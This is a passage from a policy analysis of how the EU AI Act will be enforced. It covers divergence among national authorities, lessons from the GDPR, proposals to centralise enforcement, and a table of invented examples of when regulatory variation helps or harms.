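Regulators from different professions may also look for different evidence. Buscemi and colleagues write that an engineer will assess robustness with a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while a lawyer reading Article 15 will think about obligations and the state of the art. Within one country, a medical device inspector might therefore reject a system for missing a test score, while a financial supervisor accepts a similar one because its documentation is well reasoned.

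There are no cases under the safety duties yet, so it is unclear how often this will happen. Ahern sees a related risk that the authorities running sandboxes will interpret the Act in ways that differ from the technical standards. She suggests this risk may be lower where national standards bodies help set up the sandboxes.

### Will enforcement be uneven or converge?

Marcelin cites researchers who warn of uneven enforcement because most supervision under the AI Act remains national. Ahern relies on work that treats the GDPR as a precedent and argues that different national approaches could endanger the rule of law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of approaches to AI governance, quotes the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, who see "signs of serious strain" in the Act's enforcement system.

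The best argument that divergence will carry over is that the AI Act has weaker means than the GDPR of resolving it. The EDPB can outvote a national authority, while the AI Board can only advise. But the EDPB needed that power because one authority's decision would otherwise have applied everywhere. Under the AI Act, the Commission settles disputes over national restrictions instead, though only after an authority has imposed one.

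The EU legislature is more optimistic. Its 2026 amendment allows more time for common standards and strengthens the AI Office. CEPA's *Fifty Shades of GDPR Privacy*, an article from a US think tank, says the GDPR's mixed record convinced European regulators to change how their rules are enforced.

The best argument for convergence is that common standards put the burden of proof on an authority that wants to demand more. But the standards may not set the level a system must reach. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the standard they discuss sets out metrics and methods for accuracy without specifying what score is sufficient. In 2020, Ruohonen and Hjerppe wrote that EU product safety administration had problems similar to those in data protection. They meant this as a reason not to exaggerate the GDPR's failings, but it also weakens the case for expecting product safety rules to make national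 authorities act alike.

The pessimists are mainly concerned with whether authorities will act and the optimists with what the duties will mean, so both could be right. For example, authorities might all accept the same standard on human oversight, but only a few might have the staff to check whether companies follow it. The evidence for uneven enforcement is currently stronger, because authorities' resources already differ and the standards on the safety duties don't exist yet.

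### Moving enforcement to the Commission

In their January 2026 opinion, the EDPB and EDPS accepted that supervision of the systems assigned to the AI Office would benefit from centralisation. They worried, however, that national authorities might be unable to act if the Office had not acted or did not want to. They also wanted the law to define more clearly which models would trigger the Office's exclusive power. The final amendment only partly addresses their main concern, because a national authority can ask the Office to act but cannot take over the case if the Office refuses.

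Industry has complained about fragmentation for years. Two years after the GDPR took effect, *GDPR Enforcement Is Yet To Live up to the EU’s Single Market*, a post on the technology industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, said the promise of uniform enforcement had not materialised. It asked for clear and uniform compliance advice and fewer "futile" enforcement actions. A company could want this and still oppose a powerful central regulator, because a single interpretation helps only if the company can accept it.

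Civil society groups criticize national authorities but do not necessarily trust the Commission more. The ICCL blamed Ireland for the bottleneck in GDPR enforcement and also called the Commission, which had the power to intervene, "acquiescent". If the problem is a lack of will, as noyb also believes, moving cases to Brussels helps only if the Commission is more willing to act than national authorities.

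Brito Bastos and Pałka propose a compromise for the GDPR. A new EU authority would handle only "cases of common European concern", in which data processing threatens the rights of people throughout the Union and national cooperation cannot deal with it effectively. A case might qualify because of the number of people or countries involved, the level of risk, or the difficulty of the legal question. Simple cases, such as a Hungarian pizzeria sending unwanted advertising to a former customer in Austria, would stay with national authorities.

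The AI Act divides supervision between national authorities and the AI Office partly by whether the same company built both the program and its underlying model. National authorities would supervise a start-up's CV-sorting program built on another company's model, even if it ranked applicants in all 27 countries and raised a hard question about Article 14, which would seem to make it a case of common European concern. The AI Office would supervise a rarely used program that a large model developer built on its own model.

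### When variation is useful

Having many authorities can be a safeguard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the AI Act's resilience as adequate partly because other authorities may compensate if one fails. But *Decentralized but Coordinated*, which studies GDPR enforcement as a system with several centres of decision-making, finds conflicts between authorities that the system cannot resolve. Whether variation helps therefore depends on what differs and for how long.

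Gentile and Lynskey cite the argument that EU law requires authorities to apply the GDPR consistently but does not require them to have the same strategy. On that view, Spain could inspect hospitals first while Germany started with recruitment software. They reply that different strategies can also make protection unequal, since a right means little in a country whose authority never enforces it. Both points seem correct, so different priorities are acceptable only if each authority reaches the other sectors within a reasonable time.

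The following invented examples apply this reasoning to the safety duties.

| Difference | Useful or harmful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Italy restricts a chatbot that works well in English but badly in Italian | Useful | Both countries apply the same rule to different facts |
| Spain inspects hospitals first, Germany recruiters | Acceptable for a time | Each will reach the other sector later |
| Spain requires tests for automation bias, Germany an override button, and both publish how many errors recruiters catch | Useful for a time | Other countries can adopt whichever works better |
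| The same two requirements, with no published results and no end date | Harmful | Companies face two sets of demands and regulators learn nothing |
| One country never inspects anything | Harmful | People there have rights that nobody enforces |

An experiment also needs comparable results, so the authorities would need to measure errors in the same way. If German recruiters with an override button catch as many errors as Spanish recruiters who have taken the tests, Spain has a good reason to stop requiring the tests. If the German recruiters catch far fewer, Germany has a good reason to require them too.

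The Act does not make such comparisons easy. Sandboxes are the most obvious place for experiments, but a company whose system performed badly has little reason to let the authority publish its exit report. Published reports would therefore probably make every approach look better than it was.
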